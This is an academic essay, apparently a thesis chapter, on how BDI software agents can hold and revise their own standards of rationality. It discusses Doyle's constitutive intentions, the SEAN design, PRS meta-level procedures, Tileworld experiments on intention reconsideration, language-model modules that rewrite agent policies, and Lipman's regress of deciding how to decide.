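One might also doubt that a law of thought is an intention. A person can intend to be less credulous and fail, while an agent can't fail to carry out its constitutive intentions. Doyle would reply that he uses "belief", "desire" and "intention" as technical terms, defined by the roles he gives them. That is fair, and his laws do have the persistence that Bratman thought essential to intentions. But people can accept a standard and sometimes fall short of it, which is impossible for an agent that can't break its rules.

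### Which states are legal?

The constitutive intentions that AI programs use most are conditional attitudes. A conditional attitude is an intention to have a certain attitude whenever some condition holds. Doyle's examples include a belief ("If it's Tuesday, this must be Belgium") and an intention ("Since it's raining, I'll take my umbrella"). Strictly, the condition concerns the agent's own state, so the second one depends on whether the agent believes that it is raining. The simplest kind, a simple reason, only checks which attitudes are present and which are absent:

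A without B gives c

A state S carries out this intention if it meets the following condition:

if A ⊆ S and B ∩ S = ∅, then c ∈ S

Let ι(x) be the set of states that carry out a constitutive intention x. A state S is satisfying if it carries out every constitutive intention that it contains:

S ∈ ι(x) for every constitutive intention x in S

In *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, Doyle (1989) divides an agent's constitution into a fixed constitutive logic and variable laws of thought. The logic determines which attitudes can't occur together and which require others. The agent may adopt or abandon the laws of thought. A state is legal if it conforms to the logic and satisfies the laws of thought it contains, but it doesn't have to satisfy any others.

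Suppose the courier has three possible attitudes about the roads: the belief that the river road is open, the belief that it is flooded, and the intention to take the hill road. It can also have two laws of thought:

- The default rule: ∅ without {flooded} gives open. Unless the courier believes that the river road is flooded, it believes that the road is open.
- The detour rule: {flooded} without ∅ gives hill. If the courier believes that the river road is flooded, it intends to take the hill road.

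The constitutive logic forbids believing that the road is both open and flooded. The three attitudes can be combined in eight ways:

| Attitudes about the roads | With both rules | After dropping the default rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Illegal (default rule) | Legal |
| Open | Legal | Legal |
| Flooded | Illegal (detour rule) | Illegal (detour rule) |
| Hill | Illegal (default rule) | Legal |
| Open, hill | Legal | Legal |
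| Flooded, hill | Legal | Legal |
| Open, flooded | Illegal (logic, detour rule) | Illegal (logic, detour rule) |
| Open, flooded, hill | Illegal (logic) | Illegal (logic) |

Three combinations are legal with both rules, and five without the default rule. In the two new ones, the courier has no belief about the river road. The default rule is therefore a small standard of rationality that determines what the courier should believe without evidence. By dropping it, the courier becomes able to suspend judgement without an engineer changing the program.

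If the courier instead keeps the default rule and drops the detour rule, four combinations are legal. If it drops both rules, six are legal. The full state space has 3 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 18 legal states, out of 32 possible sets of attitudes. Doyle would call this list the external view of the constitution. This is the designer's view, and it never changes. On the agent's internal view, the constitution is whatever laws the courier has at the moment, so it changes when they do.

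On either view, the courier can't repeal the ban on believing that the road is both open and flooded, and it can't change what its rules mean or whether it obeys them. Doyle's basic theory also takes as given which intentions are constitutive. These built-in standards make the represented ones effective.

### Obeying a law or repealing it

Suppose the courier has both rules and believes that the river road is open. It then sees water on the road and intends to believe that the road is flooded. Adding this belief alone would produce an illegal state. If the courier keeps both rules, it must also give up the belief that the road is open and adopt the intention to take the hill road. Doyle calls such changes automatic reasoning, because the agent makes them without deciding to.

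But the courier could also reach a legal state by dropping the detour rule. Compare the two changes:

- Obey: add "flooded", remove "open", add "hill".
- Repeal: add "flooded", remove "open", remove the detour rule.

Each changes three attitudes, and neither set of changes contains the other, so they are equally small by both measures Doyle describes for conservative agents. A courier that only tries to change as little as possible could repeal its law as soon as the law requires something. To be bound by its laws, it has to prefer states in which it keeps them or have a further law that protects them.

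Doyle's theory allows such a law because constitutive intentions can also be about changes of state, so the laws in the present state can restrict the next step. Suppose the courier has a law that it must not drop the detour rule in its next step. It could still repeal the rule in two steps, by dropping the protecting law first. If the protecting law also protects itself, the courier can never repeal either of them. Doyle observes that constitutions, charters and regulations have much the same effect, and differ mainly in who makes them and how hard they are to change.

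Laws about changes can conflict. Suppose one law tells the courier to believe every new traffic message, and another tells it to delete any belief that comes from an unknown sender. When an unknown sender reports that the hill road is open, no next state can both include and exclude that belief. Doyle describes two remedies:

- A constitutive priority puts one law first and postpones the other. The courier adopts the belief now and deletes it at the next step. Postponing a law can amount to dropping it, since its condition may no longer hold by then.
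- A constitutive preference selects which laws to follow when priorities aren't enough. The courier might always prefer laws that protect it from bad information to laws that add information. It would then never adopt the belief.

The agent uses only a small set of simple preferences, so that it can resolve conflicts quickly. The designer also has to ensure that these preferences are consistent, for instance by having the agent check each new one against the others before adopting it.

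BOID agents needed something like constitutive preferences. If a BOID agent's fixed priority order were a constitutive preference, it would be one of the agent's own attitudes, and replacing it would change which hotel the agent books.

### Falling short of one's own laws

Doyle also thinks that almost any complex agent will have inconsistent attitudes. An expert system that draws on several experts, for example, will contain their disagreements. He compares the attitudes of such an agent to committee members who disagree. The agent needs a procedure for choosing which attitudes to act on, and it can then store the chosen ones in a self-image, which he calls ME.

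An agent's self-image can be smaller than its full set of attitudes, when the agent leaves some out to avoid a conflict. Doyle calls this the "will to cohere". The self-image can also be larger, as when the agent adopts temporary preferences to act. Constitutive intentions determine how the self-image relates to the rest of the agent's mind. The agent may form its self-image from its attitudes, or reorganise its attitudes to fit its self-image.

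In this version of the theory, an agent can break its own rules. Doyle treats the members of a group as part of the group's environment, so a group can have a law about its members that they don't satisfy. Suppose the courier's self-image includes the rule that it trusts records over rumours, but one of its older beliefs about Mill Lane still rests on a rumour. That belief is then in what Doyle calls an illegal state with respect to the self-image. Such a failure was impossible when every state had to satisfy its own laws. Allowing it is closer to the way people relate to their standards, but having the rule no longer guarantees that the courier follows it, so something must still bring the belief into line.

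One part of an agent can also make laws for another part, or for itself in the future. The agent would then have some control over which of its intentions are constitutive, which the basic theory didn't allow.

### What a strong constitution does

Doyle compares agents by how rational they are and by how strong their constitutions are. Rationality has two aspects:

- Coherence: one agent is more coherent than another if its constitutive logic rules out more inconsistent combinations of attitudes and draws more conclusions.
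- Optimality: one agent is more rational than another if, whenever the two have the same knowledge, it takes more preferences into account. More precisely, the preferences it uses must make every distinction that the other's make. This has to hold both when it chooses what to change and when it chooses how to accommodate the change.

A courier that considers time and battery charge when comparing roads is therefore more rational than one that considers only time, though it may not get better results. Doyle gives the example of a chess program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead. The program can find the right move with a shallow search but reject it after a deeper one. So he measures rationality by what the agent takes into account. Many pairs of agents can't be ranked this way, such as a courier that considers only time and another that considers only battery charge.

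One constitution is stronger than another if its logic is at least as strict and each of its laws allows no more states than the other's. Doyle's printed condition on laws has the comparison backwards, but he correctly concludes that every state legal under the stronger constitution is also legal under the weaker one. Suppose a second courier has the same two rules as the first, but its logic allows it to believe that the road is both open and flooded, so it has four legal combinations instead of three. When it learns of the flood, it may end up with both beliefs and have to think to notice the contradiction, which the first courier avoids automatically.

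The automatic reasoning in an agent's constitution guarantees a minimum level of rationality without taking time or attention, while the time available limits the maximum. Doyle notes that a novice has to carry out every step consciously and keep track of where he is, while an expert does most of this without noticing. Because keeping track also takes attention, Doyle thinks an agent with weak automatic reasoning will find hard problems exponentially harder. He considers this plausible but doesn't prove it.

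A constitution can also make an agent less rational. Doyle emphasised in 1989 that this has nothing to do with limited time or memory. With both rules in force, even an infinitely fast courier couldn't suspend judgement about the river road, although that might be the most rational response to a vague rumour. The rules ensure that the courier always has a belief about the road, but sometimes it will have a belief that it shouldn't.

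### The cost of rules that are easy to change

An agent might accept such limits because what is rational in the short run is often irrational in the long run. Doyle uses the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The rope would not have worked if he could have untied himself whenever that seemed best.

A rule that is easy to change also takes up time, because the agent can always ask whether to change it. Suppose the courier needs two minutes to review a rule and passes forty junctions a day. Reviewing the rule at every junction takes eighty minutes a day, while reviewing it only at the depot takes two. Even if the rule is bad and wastes a minute at each junction, the courier who waits until the depot loses forty-two minutes in total and can drop the rule that evening.

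Reviews can also lead to the wrong answer. Doyle points out that it is much easier to act on what one has learned than to remember why one learned it. The courier may no longer have any record of the dozens of bad mornings that led it to adopt a rule. When it reviews the rule on a good morning, it sees the rule's drawbacks that day but not the problems the rule prevents. It therefore has a special reason to distrust its own judgement, of the kind Bratman thought could justify keeping a rule despite an apparent exception. But this argument only works if the rule came from experience, and a bad rule from a careless designer would get the same protection.

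### A program that describes itself

Doyle had worked on a program of this kind before he developed the theory. His *Reflexive Interpreters* (1978) proposed problem solvers with enough information about themselves to control their own reasoning. His MIT doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action and Introspection* (1980), gave a full design for a program called SEAN. SEAN treats reasoning as a kind of action, so it can decide what to infer the same way it decides what to do.

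SEAN stores each concept as a named set of axioms in a language close to ordinary predicate logic. One set can refer to another by name, so SEAN can represent how its concept of a horse relates to its concept of an animal. The whole program is also such a set. It contains all the others and can refer to itself by name, so SEAN can represent in the same language that a possible belief is consistent with all its current beliefs. It also uses this language to describe its desires, intentions, inferences and skills.

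Each time SEAN makes an inference, it records the step, and Doyle calls this record a reason. An attitude is in force only while at least one of the reasons for it is valid, and one reason can defeat another. In his example, a robot called Robbie is about to go through a door when a woman approaches:

1. Chivalry is a reason to hold the door for her.
2. She may find chivalry insulting. This defeats the first reason, but it isn't a reason to let the door close.
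3. Ordinary politeness is a reason to hold the door for anyone, and nothing defeats it.

Robbie holds the door out of politeness. Doyle adds that if Robbie had travelled back to the early twentieth century, the change of period would defeat his reason against acting from chivalry, and he could act from it after all. Robbie judges his reasons as well as his options, using rules that Doyle calls policies, which are intentions that express the program's values and take effect when it makes decisions. SEAN can compare two values case by case without assigning either a number, and it can find that they aren't comparable.

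Recording reasons, as SEAN does, also fixes a weakness in the later theory. In that theory, the courier can drop its default rule and still believe that the river road is open, because the definition of a legal state doesn't require attitudes to have support. In SEAN, dropping the rule would also remove any belief that depended only on it.

SEAN can change any of its attitudes by defeating the reasons for them. It can also change its skills. When a procedure fails, SEAN finds the fault in the underlying plan, repairs the plan and turns it back into a procedure that runs without reflection. This lets SEAN reflect on only a few important steps and leave most of the work to procedures it has already checked.

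### What Doyle built, and what came of it

No complete version of SEAN existed when Doyle finished the thesis. He is candid about the state of its parts:

| Part | State in 1980 |
|---|---|
| Language for describing concepts and attitudes | Several versions, none as complete as the design |
| System for maintaining reasons | Not fully built, but based on an earlier program that many others had used |
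| Interpreter, which reflects and then acts | Several simpler versions, tested on small problems |
| Deliberation | A first version, tested as part of the interpreter |
| Deliberate changes to beliefs, values and skills | Some techniques tested, others completely untested |

The part that matters most for revising standards was therefore among the least tested.

Doyle says he did not finish because he lacked time, was unsure how to build the databases, and had computers that were too small. His programs could use fifteen minutes of processor time on a trivial problem and run out of memory. He guessed that a program that recorded so much about its own reasoning would need about a hundred times as much space as a traditional one.

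The obvious objection is that this uses too many computing resources. Doyle replies that it is "too expensive not to record and use this information", because a program that discards it has to search blindly, and the number of steps in a blind search grows exponentially. Suppose a self-describing program takes 100*n* steps on a problem of size *n*, while a searching program takes 2ⁿ. At size 10 they are about equal, with 1,000 steps against 1,024. At size 20 the first takes 2,000 steps and the second more than a million. The reply is a good one if the work of self-description grows in proportion to the problem, as Doyle expected, but tests on small problems can't show this. He thought a proper test would need computers a thousand times larger. These have long been available, so memory is no longer the main obstacle.

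Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Modelling Deliberation, Action and Introspection* (1980) requested $62,055 for Doyle to continue his work there with John McCarthy. Batali's *Computational Introspection* discussed Doyle's design alongside systems by Brian Smith and Richard Weyhrauch, which could also manipulate representations of their own programs. Batali argued that an agent without introspection can't represent some of the problems it needs to solve. He thought an intelligent agent should both embody a theory of intelligent action and represent it. The courier with a belief about its own ten-minute threshold did both, but its belief had no effect on the threshold.

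Doyle came to think that introspection was less essential. In 1980 he wrote that people need self-consciousness to survive, but by 1988 he found it curious how dispensable it was, since people manage almost every activity necessary to life without it. He now thought its main benefit was that agents that examine themselves improve faster. He also revised his account of rules such as the courier's default. He and the computer scientist Drew McDermott had earlier translated such rules into a logic in which the courier would believe that the road is open as long as this is consistent with its other beliefs. But consistency is hard to compute, and a simple reason only requires that the belief in a flood be absent. This simpler check can go wrong, because a courier that believes the river is above three metres, and that the road floods at three metres, will still assume that the road is open if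 it hasn't yet inferred that the road is flooded.

The thesis requires an intelligent machine to be able to change any of its facts and procedures, "whether 'built-in' or not", but also to have built-in values that stop it from lightly changing itself out of existence. These requirements are hard to combine. If the machine can defeat those values like any others, they protect it only while it keeps them, and if it can't, there is something it can't change. The later theory lets a designer either put the values in the fixed part of the constitution or leave them in the variable part and make them hard to repeal, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

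## Can a running agent choose how it deliberates?

SEAN was still a partly tested design when Doyle finished his thesis, but BDI programs with some control over their own reasoning have been running since the 1980s. They have less control than Doyle wanted. A typical program can choose which procedure to use for a decision, or whether to stop and reconsider a route, but its designer sets the standards for judging those choices.

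### Procedures for choosing procedures

Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others at SRI International built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) in the 1980s. A PRS agent's know-how consists of knowledge areas, each of which gives a series of steps for reaching a goal or responding to an event and the conditions under which it applies. Some knowledge areas belong to the meta-level, the part of an agent that reasons about its own reasoning. They have the same form as the others, but their conditions can refer to the agent's goals, its intentions and the knowledge areas that apply.

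In PRS, the courier could choose a charging point more cautiously when it carries medicine than when it carries office paper. Suppose the fast charger takes 10 minutes on 19 days out of 20 and 60 minutes on the other day, which averages 12.5 minutes. The slow charger always takes 20. The programmer writes one knowledge area for using each charger and two meta-level ones for choosing between them. With office paper on board, the courier should choose the lowest average time, and with medicine, the lowest worst case. When it is carrying insulin, the decision goes like this:

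1. The battery runs low, and the courier acquires the goal of charging it.
2. The interpreter, which is the program that runs the main loop, finds that both charger procedures apply. It records this fact as one of the courier's beliefs.
3. The new belief triggers the meta-level procedure for medicine, which compares 60 minutes with 20 and selects the slow charger.
4. The interpreter checks whether any other meta-level procedure applies. None does, so using the slow charger becomes an intention.

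With a load of office paper, the same courier compares 12.5 minutes with 20 and goes to the fast charger.

If the agent carries both kinds of parcel, both meta-level procedures apply. As with any other choice, the interpreter records that both apply and looks for a further procedure to choose between them, such as one that puts medicine first. If the programmer hasn't written one, the interpreter picks at random.

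PRS could handle large applications. The fault-diagnosis system for the space shuttle's thrusters had more than 100 knowledge areas and more than 25 meta-level ones. The shuttle's mission controllers wrote the procedures specific to the thrusters, and the developers tested the system in a simulator.

The PRS courier has beliefs about its own options and applies different standards of choice to different loads. But it can't conclude that worst cases matter less than it had assumed. It uses the cautious rule for medicine because the programmer assigned that rule to medicine.

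PRS has a fixed main loop, but developers who use 3APL, a BDI language from Utrecht University, can program the loop in a second language with commands for selecting a goal, applying a rule or executing a plan. A developer could make the courier finish each delivery before considering another, switch between deliveries as it goes, or finish medicine deliveries one at a time but switch between paper ones. Meta-APL uses a single language for both the agent's program and its deliberation. Its rules can check which plans the agent has and how far each has got, then schedule some and delete others. The language is general enough that its designers translated Jason and 3APL programs into it, along with the deliberation cycles that run them. In all these systems, the agent can change how it deliberates as it runs, but the developer has written both the alternatives and the conditions for switching.

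### Which options get past the filter?

Bratman, Israel and Pollack did not specify what should trigger the filter override, which lets an agent consider an option that conflicts with its intentions. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to test possible answers. They expected the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning to depend largely on the environment, so they made both the agent and the environment adjustable.

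Tileworld is a grid with holes, loose tiles and obstacles. The agent earns points by pushing tiles into a hole until it is full, and new holes can appear while it works. As Cariani explains, one version of the agent deliberated by estimating a "likely value" for each hole h:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ))

Here dist(a, h) is the agent's distance from the hole, and the sum covers the tiles needed to fill it. Each tile's distance counts twice, presumably because the agent has to go out to the tile and come back. The override used a simpler comparison. It let a new hole through if its score beat the current target's by more than a threshold, v:

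score(new) − score(current) > v

Suppose the agent is 6 steps from a hole worth 12 points, which needs one tile that lies 3 steps from it. The hole's likely value is 12/(6 + 6) = 1. A hole worth 15 points then appears 4 steps from the agent, but it needs two tiles, which lie 4 and 5 steps from it. Its likely value is 15/(4 + 8 + 10), or about 0.68. If v is 2, the agent considers the new hole because it is worth 3 points more than the old one. It deliberates and finds that its old target is still better, so the effort is wasted. If v is 5, the agent ignores the new hole, but it would also ignore a 16-point hole right beside it. If v is negative, the agent also considers holes worth less than its target.

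Cariani argues that an override has to make some mistakes. One that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

Comparing scores also suits only some tasks. Suppose an agent needs 100 points as soon as possible. It has 97 and is heading for an 8-point hole 12 steps away when a 3-point hole appears next to it. The new hole would let it finish almost at once, but the override blocks it because it is worth less. An override that compared the overall desirability of the two options would choose the nearer hole, but making that comparison is most of the work of deliberation.

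Cariani therefore proposes that the override compare features the agent can check with almost no computation, such as points and distance, each with its own threshold. An option passes if it is much better on any one feature, so the 3-point hole passes on distance. This seems the right kind of compromise, but it will cause more false alarms. A nearly worthless hole beside the agent would also pass, and every feature the designer adds is another way to interrupt the agent. Cariani calls for simulations to compare the proposal with its rivals, but hasn't run any.

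### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested reconsideration policies in a simpler version of Tileworld. Their agents had no override and reconsidered on a schedule instead. According to Cariani, they compared three kinds:

- A cautious agent reconsiders at every tick of the clock.
- A bold agent doesn't reconsider until it has finished with its current intention.
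- An agent in between reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks.

The courier's cautious and bold policies are named after these agents. Cariani would rather call the bold agents stubborn, since changing one's plans can be bolder than keeping them.

The bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time reconsidering decisions that were still good, while the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. This fits Pollack and Ringuette's expectation that no policy is best everywhere. But to choose a schedule, the designer has to know how fast the world will change, and the courier may find quiet roads in the morning and roadworks in the afternoon.

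### An agent that sets its own level of commitment

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, gave this choice to the running agent in 2001. They adapted a method from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more action with a cost and a benefit. At any moment the agent has a default action, which here is the next step of its current plan. It deliberates only if doing so has a positive value:

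value of deliberating = expected improvement in what the agent does − cost of the time

For example, suppose one traffic message in four has led the courier to a better road, saving 12 minutes each time, and comparing roads takes 6 minutes. The expected saving is 3 minutes, so deliberating has a value of 3 − 6 = −3 minutes, and the courier drives on. This calculation lets a program apply Bratman's argument for leaving most intentions alone.

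Working out the exact value of deliberating could take longer than deliberating, so Schut and Wooldridge used a rough estimate. Their Tileworld agent fills a hole by walking to it, and it always chooses the nearest one. It continues towards its target as long as:

distance to the target < average distance / new holes

The average distance is the mean of the distances from the agent to each square on the grid. "New holes" is the number of holes likely to have appeared since the agent last deliberated. The agent calculates it from the rate at which holes appear, without being told when or where they do.

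Suppose the agent is 5 steps from its target and expects that two new holes have appeared. Because it can move diagonally, its average distance to the squares of a 20 by 20 grid is about 6.7 steps from near the centre and 12.8 from a corner. Near the centre, 6.7/2 is about 3.4, less than 5, so it reconsiders. In the corner, 12.8/2 is 6.4, more than 5, so it continues. The agent also becomes more committed as it approaches its target. When it is two steps from a target near the centre, it reconsiders only if it expects at least four new holes.

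Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one. All three could see the whole grid, and their actions always had the expected result. The settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Grid | 20 by 20 squares |
| Score for each hole | 10 |
| How long a hole lasts | 240 to 960 units of time |
| Time between new holes | 60 to 240 units of time |
| Dynamism (how fast the world changes relative to the agent) | 1 to 80 |
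| Time needed to form a plan | 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps |
| Length of a trial | 15,000 steps |
| Number of trials | 25 |

If hole lifetimes are measured in the world's time rather than the agent's, a hole lasts at least 240 of the agent's steps at a dynamism of 1, but only 3 to 12 at a dynamism of 80. Many holes would then disappear before the agent could cross the grid.

They measured three things:

- Effectiveness is the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved.
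- Commitment is how much of a plan the agent carries out before it plans again. With k steps carried out from a plan of n steps, it is (k − 1)/(n − 1), so a cautious agent always has 0 and a bold agent 1.
- The cost of acting is the number of steps on which the agent moves.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every level of dynamism. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, above which the cautious one did better. The adaptive agent's lead over the bold agent shrank as planning took longer. When planning took four steps, the two were about equally effective, but the adaptive agent moved much less. Slow planning reduced the cautious agent's effectiveness the most, because that agent made a new plan after every step.

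Oddly, the bold agent did better in slow worlds even when planning took no time, so that stopping to think did not delay the cautious agent. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick to a plan when little is likely to change. Perhaps the cautious agent did worse because it abandoned half-finished journeys. If so, commitment has a benefit beyond saving time on deliberation.

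The adaptive agent's commitment fell as the world changed faster. More surprisingly, it also fell as planning took longer, though slow planning would seem to be a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is making a long plan, so it has more reason to reconsider. But the Tileworld rule leaves out the general formula's penalty for time spent. It accounts for the new holes that appear during slow planning, but not for the steps that another round of planning would use up. This may be part of why the adaptive agent lost its lead.

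Cariani has other doubts about the rule because it ignores how much each hole is worth and how near the new holes are, both of which affect whether deliberation is worthwhile. Ignoring the holes' values did no harm in this experiment, where every hole was worth 10 points, but it could do a lot of harm in the original Tileworld, where the scores vary.

### Who decides what counts as success?

Schut and Wooldridge conclude that their adaptive agent outperforms agents with fixed policies. Judged by effectiveness alone, it clearly does so only when planning takes no time. When planning is slow, the conclusion depends on treating its fewer moves as an advantage. They could have made the effectiveness measure account for moves, but kept the two separate so that their results could be compared with earlier ones.

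The choice of performance measure can determine which policy is better. Suppose a bold and an adaptive courier each deliver 40 parcels a day, but the bold one drives 90 kilometres and the adaptive one 60. A clinic that cares only about deliveries has no reason to prefer either, but a company that pays for electricity will prefer the adaptive courier. If the bold courier delivered 41 parcels, the company's preference would depend on whether one more parcel is worth an extra 30 kilometres of driving.

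Neither courier can settle that question. An adaptive agent changes how committed it is to a plan, but it always uses the same rule, and it never finds out how effective it has been. If its designers introduced holes worth 100 points, it would still compare distances and could not tell that the rule had become a bad one. It also can't decide that a long walk is worse than a missed hole. The experimenters make that judgement afterwards, when they compare the graphs.

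An agent that monitored its own score could choose its reconsideration policy on evidence, which none of these agents did. It could try the bold policy on Monday and the cautious one on Tuesday, then keep whichever scored higher. It would still treat the score itself as a fixed standard.

### Language models and learned components

Schut and Wooldridge gave their agent the rate at which holes appear and assumed that it never changed. They suggested that a later agent could learn the rate through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Researchers have since added learned components to many parts of BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini sort this work by whether the component serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. Their scheme has no separate category for the deliberation cycle, so an agent that learned when to reconsider would have to be classed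 under one of those four.

They also warn of a trend towards "eliminativism", in which developers rely on a language model and drop beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary. An agent built that way might still change how it deliberates, but engineers would find it harder to identify what had changed. In a BDI program, the reconsideration policy is a specific part of the loop, so an engineer can inspect it before and after a change.

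*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which keeps the BDI structure but expresses its contents in ordinary language. Its beliefs are sentences. To check whether they satisfy a plan's conditions, it uses a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If no plan fits, a policy learned through reinforcement selects an action. A courier built this way could learn what to do at an unfamiliar kind of barrier, but it would always try its written plans before the learned policy because the design fixes that order.

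Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, come closer to an agent that can change its own deliberation. They place a module driven by a language model beside an ordinary BDI loop. The module monitors the agent's experience for needs and opportunities that its present knowledge, goals and actions can't deal with. It can then change the agent at three levels:

- how the agent interprets what it perceives and draws inferences
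- which goals it has and by what policy it selects intentions
- which actions and plans it can carry out, by writing new code

The second level includes part of the agent's standards. In principle, the module could replace a policy of always choosing the nearest parcel with one based on both distance and waiting time.

Robol and Giorgini tested a prototype in a changing simulated world with other agents, based on the parcel-delivery environment Deliveroo.js. The agent started with a natural-language description of the world and a small set of commands, but no goals or task-specific knowledge. When it perceived something that it couldn't interpret or use, the module wrote new goals and code, which the agent tried out, keeping only what worked. The agent discovered workable goals and produced working behaviour, but it had trouble building on earlier behaviour and became less robust as the world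 grew more complex.

Robol and Giorgini report no success rates, no comparison with an agent that lacks the module, and no case in which the module changed the policy for selecting intentions. The prototype apparently used GPT-4o, so its difficulties may not be a good guide to what newer models could do in the same design. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a language model changes a BDI agent's reconsideration policy and the agent does better as a result.

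It is also unclear whether such a change would be the agent's own. The module works independently of the loop in which the agent forms beliefs and intentions, so the loop could receive a new policy much as the household robot Bobby received software updates. Unlike Bobby's updates, the new policy would come from inside the system and respond to its experience. The case for calling the change self-revision would be stronger if the module's reasons for it became beliefs that the agent could examine and reject.

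Some designers would rather not let a language model change such policies. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that language models propose beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules in the surrounding architecture determine which to adopt and when to revise them. The courier's language model could then suggest the hill road, but it couldn't lower the threshold that the suggestion has to meet. This makes the agent easier to check but gives up the flexibility that Robol and Giorgini want.

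### Deciding how to decide

To rewrite the courier's reconsideration policy, the module would need a way to compare policies and something to determine when to stop comparing. If the courier chose these too, it would need a method for making that choice, then a method for choosing that method, and so on in a regress of deciding how to decide.

Most programs end the regress with a fixed interpreter. In PRS, the courier with a mixed load first has to choose between chargers, then between rules for choosing chargers, and then perhaps between rules for choosing rules. The programmer has written a limited number of procedures, and when none of them applies, the interpreter picks at random. It does this without deciding to, much as an agent obeys Doyle's constitutive intentions. A careless programmer can still cause an endless loop, for example by writing a meta-level procedure that triggers itself.

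Schut and Wooldridge's agent stops sooner. It decides whether to deliberate, but never whether to make that decision, because its rule runs on every pass. This is sensible because the rule takes so little time to run that higher levels of checking would soon take more time than they could save. If comparing roads takes six minutes and checking whether to compare them takes one second, a further check on whether to make the first one could save only that second, as long as the first check gives reasonable results.

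That is a good reason for a designer to stop, but the agent doesn't have that reason. The program stops deliberating where it does because of how its interpreter works. This doesn't establish that stopping there is rational, which the designer has decided on the agent's behalf.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman looks for an answer that doesn't depend on cutting the regress short. He starts from a puzzle that the statistician L. J. Savage raised about expected utility theory. The theory says that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should work out the digit, even if this costs more than the prize. Economists could respond by assuming that people choose the best decision procedure, taking into account the effort of thinking. But if finding the best action is too hard for them, finding the best procedure may be too.

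Lipman's own example, detailed in one of his footnotes, is a choice between $100 and a prize that depends on whether a particular 500-digit number is prime. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. These terms determine which option is better, but a person who knows them may not know which it is. Lipman represents this by letting her regard both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible. She can take the $100, take the gamble or try to test the number. To test it, she could use her calculator, but she may not know whether it can handle a number that long. She could also buy a book of algorithms, but she may not know which book is any good.

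He builds these choices up in levels:

- D₀ contains the basic actions, and S₀ contains what the agent is unsure of about them.
- D₁ contains every procedure for investigating S₀ and then acting. It includes D₀, since one procedure is to act at once.
- S₁ contains the new uncertainty that these procedures bring, such as how long each would take.
- D₂ contains every procedure for investigating S₀ and S₁ and then acting, and so on.

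The regress ends if it reaches a fixed point, a level where applying the same step again adds nothing new. The agent's options then already include every way of resolving its uncertainty, and the model already includes its uncertainty about every option.

Going through all the finite levels does not, in general, reach a fixed point. For example, a procedure might make one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, because each finite level leaves out most of its computations. Lipman therefore adds a level after all the finite ones and continues from there. Mathematicians number such levels with ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

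He proves that this process always reaches a fixed point. Any one procedure can produce only a limited number of different histories, where a history is a series of computations and their results. If each computation has #L possible results, the number of histories is at most:

(#L)⁰ + (#L)¹ + (#L)² + …

Lipman also limits how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can use. With both limits, he can choose a level so high that each procedure draws only on levels up to some lower one. Every procedure available at the chosen level was therefore already available at a lower level, so the set of options has stopped growing.

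Without the limit on computations, the agent could have a separate computation to test for every set of possible states. Because there are always more sets of states than states, each level would create more procedures than its states could describe, and the process would never end. The limit can still be extremely large, even infinite. The ordinary sequence D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on is enough if computations have finitely many possible results and use finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and there is a maximum number of steps. A courier with a small computer and a deadline would probably meet these conditions.

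Lipman is explicit that the theorist, not the agent, goes through the levels, in order to describe all the agent's options and how the agent perceives them. The agent takes the option that seems best to it, which may be to accept the $100 without testing anything. Its perceptions may be badly wrong. The result shows that economists can consistently describe someone with limited rationality as choosing the procedure that seems best to her, which the regress had seemed to rule out. A programmer can't use the result to build a courier, because the courier would need a view about every procedure in an enormous set before it started, and the proof takes those views as given.

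The proof also assumes that an agent will choose what seems best to it. Lipman argues that nothing could explain why someone who sees one option as best would take another. The courier with beliefs about its own override seems to be a counterexample, since it can see that the hill road would save time but its override blocks the plan. Lipman could reply that a blocked plan isn't one of the courier's options, so the courier still does the best it can. In that case, the courier's options depend partly on an override it didn't choose.

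## What state of mind is it to accept a standard of rationality?

The courier robot didn't choose its override, but it can still judge it. Suppose that after studying its tally of lost minutes, the courier accepts that it should reopen a route for any saving of at least eight minutes, but its built-in threshold is still ten. When a traffic message reports a possible saving of nine minutes, the override blocks it and the courier drives on, which is a mistake by the standard the courier now accepts.

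How the courier responds to the mistake depends on what kind of state accepting the standard is. It might be a belief about what is rational, a preference about the courier's own states of mind, a policy, or a separate state that the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls accepting a norm. An agent in any of these states can fall short of its standard, unlike an agent bound by Doyle's constitutive intentions.

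### A belief about what is rational

On the simplest view, the courier accepts its standard by believing that it ought to reopen a route whenever doing so would save eight minutes or more. This belief can still be true after the courier has driven past a nine-minute saving, whereas a belief that it always does reopen routes at that threshold would be false. The courier can therefore log the incident as an error and tell the dispatcher about it. But it might do no more than that, because believing that it ought to do something doesn't by itself make it act.

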